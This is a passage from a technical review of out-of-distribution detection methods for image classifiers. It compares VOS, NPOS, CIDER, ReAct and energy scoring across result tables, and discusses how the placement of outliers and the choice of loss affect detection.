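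| Method | AUROC (%), CIFAR-100 | FPR95 (%), CIFAR-100 | AUROC (%), ImageNet | FPR95 (%), ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no fine-tuning | 72.2 | 81.1 | 67.9 | 91.0 |
| AugMix, no outliers | 72.1 | 81.8 | 69.3 | 88.4 |
| VOS | 70.5 | 79.4 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
| NPOS | 72.6 | 77.8 | 69.2 | 88.5 |

VOS had a lower AUROC than energy alone in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, although its FPR95 was usually slightly better. NPOS beat VOS on both measures in all eight. That consistency is some evidence for NPOS, but not necessarily for its sampler. AugMix fine-tunes the classifier on altered copies of the training images, without any outliers, and did about as well as NPOS on ImageNet.

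It is also unclear how the NPOS outliers could help here. In the original method, they improve detection only through their effect on the encoder. If Miao and colleagues kept that design, freezing the encoder would have prevented the outliers from improving detection, and the gain would more likely have come from the prototype loss.

Densities are also hard for any sampler to estimate in this setting, because each model may keep only 2,000 images from earlier CIFAR-100 classes. When it learns the last ten classes, it has about 22 images for each of the other 90, too few to locate the edge of a class with much confidence.

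### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons agree that VOS adds little to energy scoring, but they disagree about whether it does harm. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used ResNet networks and averaged over six OOD datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet-100. ReAct, one of their baselines, caps unusually large activations at test time and needs no retraining:

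| Method | FPR95 (%), CIFAR-10 | AUROC (%), CIFAR-10 | FPR95 (%), CIFAR-100 | AUROC (%), CIFAR-100 | FPR95 (%), ImageNet-100 | AUROC (%), ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 26.69 | 93.17 | 69.41 | 83.64 | 59.85 | 88.20 |
| ReAct | 27.76 | 93.29 | 50.56 | 88.30 | 44.06 | 90.45 |
| VOS | 27.01 | 94.04 | 80.53 | 79.03 | 57.85 | 88.07 |
| CIDER | 16.22 | 97.05 | 50.66 | 86.70 | 48.03 | 91.11 |
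| NPOS | 18.67 | 96.32 | 45.84 | 88.31 | 36.13 | 92.23 |

In one comparison on CIFAR-100, VOS has an FPR95 eleven points worse than energy alone. Tao and colleagues used the same architecture, a ResNet-34, and found VOS almost ten points better. Ye and colleagues used a wider network and found energy better by about five points. The effect of VOS on this dataset evidently depends on training details that the papers don't isolate.

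NPOS is still clearly better than VOS, but other methods achieve much of the same improvement. CIDER, which uses no outliers, beats NPOS on CIFAR-10. ReAct matches NPOS's AUROC on CIFAR-100, but not its FPR95. On ImageNet-100, combining ReAct with DICE, which ignores the less important weights in the final layer, gives an FPR95 of 34.75%, slightly better than NPOS.

Regmi tested the methods in harder conditions. For two datasets of aircraft and cars, the OOD images show models left out of training. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the OOD images share misleading features with the training images, such as a water background that usually accompanies water birds. The table gives AUROC:

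| Method | Aircraft (%) | Cars (%) | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 85.80 | 86.83 | 77.66 | 82.50 | 80.84 | 91.63 |
| VOS | 85.37 | 86.42 | 78.65 | 82.56 | 81.42 | 92.04 |
| CIDER | 54.08 | 54.30 | 84.61 | 85.35 | 77.22 | 94.49 |
| NPOS | 72.02 | 55.95 | 89.01 | 82.06 | 84.06 | 93.51 |

VOS stays within one point of the energy score on all six datasets. NPOS is eleven points better than the energy score on Waterbirds but barely better than chance on cars. CIDER also fails on cars, which again suggests that the problem is the embedding, or the difficulty of training it on fine-grained classes, rather than the sampler. On aircraft, NPOS is 18 points better than CIDER, but its standard deviation between runs is six points.

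Regmi's results on ImageNet-100 are slightly better for VOS. Its FPR95 was 40.99%, six points better than energy's. But VOS no longer leads the methods that leave the network unchanged. Softmax confidence did about as well, at 41.24%, and SCALE, which rescales a trained network's activations, did better, at 35.21%.

### Placement when outliers train the encoder

Two methods train the encoder directly on outliers taken from training images, which gives a better idea of what placement can achieve.

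Ye and colleagues take outliers from the backgrounds of training images. Before the final averaging step, a convolutional network has a separate feature vector for each region of the image. They select the regions to which the classifier gives the correct class a probability below 1% (10% for CIFAR-10), and add a loss that shortens their feature vectors:

L = mean of max(‖z‖ − μ, 0)

where μ is a length below which there is no penalty. Because the vectors come from real images, the loss also changes the encoder. With energy as the test score, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 69.41% to 35.20%, and on ImageNet-100 from 59.85% to 33.36%. The comparison appears to be with the network before fine-tuning, so some of the gain could come from the extra epochs.

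Background boxes harmed detection in Du and colleagues' experiment, so background is not inherently a good or bad source of outliers. Ye and colleagues select regions that the classifier doesn't associate with the image's class, and their loss acts on feature length, whereas Du and colleagues' loss compares energies through a learned head. The tasks also differ, and no experiment shows which of these differences matters most.

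Regmi varied the placement of the outliers while keeping the same loss and network. The method finds the pixels that most affect the logit of the correct class, then alters them enough to destroy the object. One version adds the gradient to those pixels, which raises the logit and makes the network respond to the damaged image more as it would to a familiar one. A second version subtracts the gradient, which lowers the logit. A third version shuffles the pixels.

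| Change to the important pixels | FPR95 (%), cars | AUROC (%), cars | FPR95 (%), aircraft | AUROC (%), aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradient | 40.76 | 91.86 | 47.94 | 89.75 |
| Subtract the gradient | 60.20 | 86.27 | 50.15 | 83.64 |
| Shuffle | 63.84 | 85.38 | 47.98 | 83.87 |

Using outliers whose features resemble those of the training data raised AUROC by five to seven points on both datasets, but had a negligible effect on FPR95 on aircraft.

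The choice of loss mattered about as much as placement. The original loss pushes the class probabilities towards equality. Replacing it with an energy loss, while keeping the best outliers, lowered AUROC from 91.86% to 86.46% on cars and from 89.75% to 84.47% on aircraft. Regmi also standardises each feature vector to have a fixed mean and spread, and removing this step while keeping the original loss lowered AUROC by one or two points. Placement can make a substantial difference when the encoder learns from the outliers, but a poor choice of loss can cancel most of the benefit.
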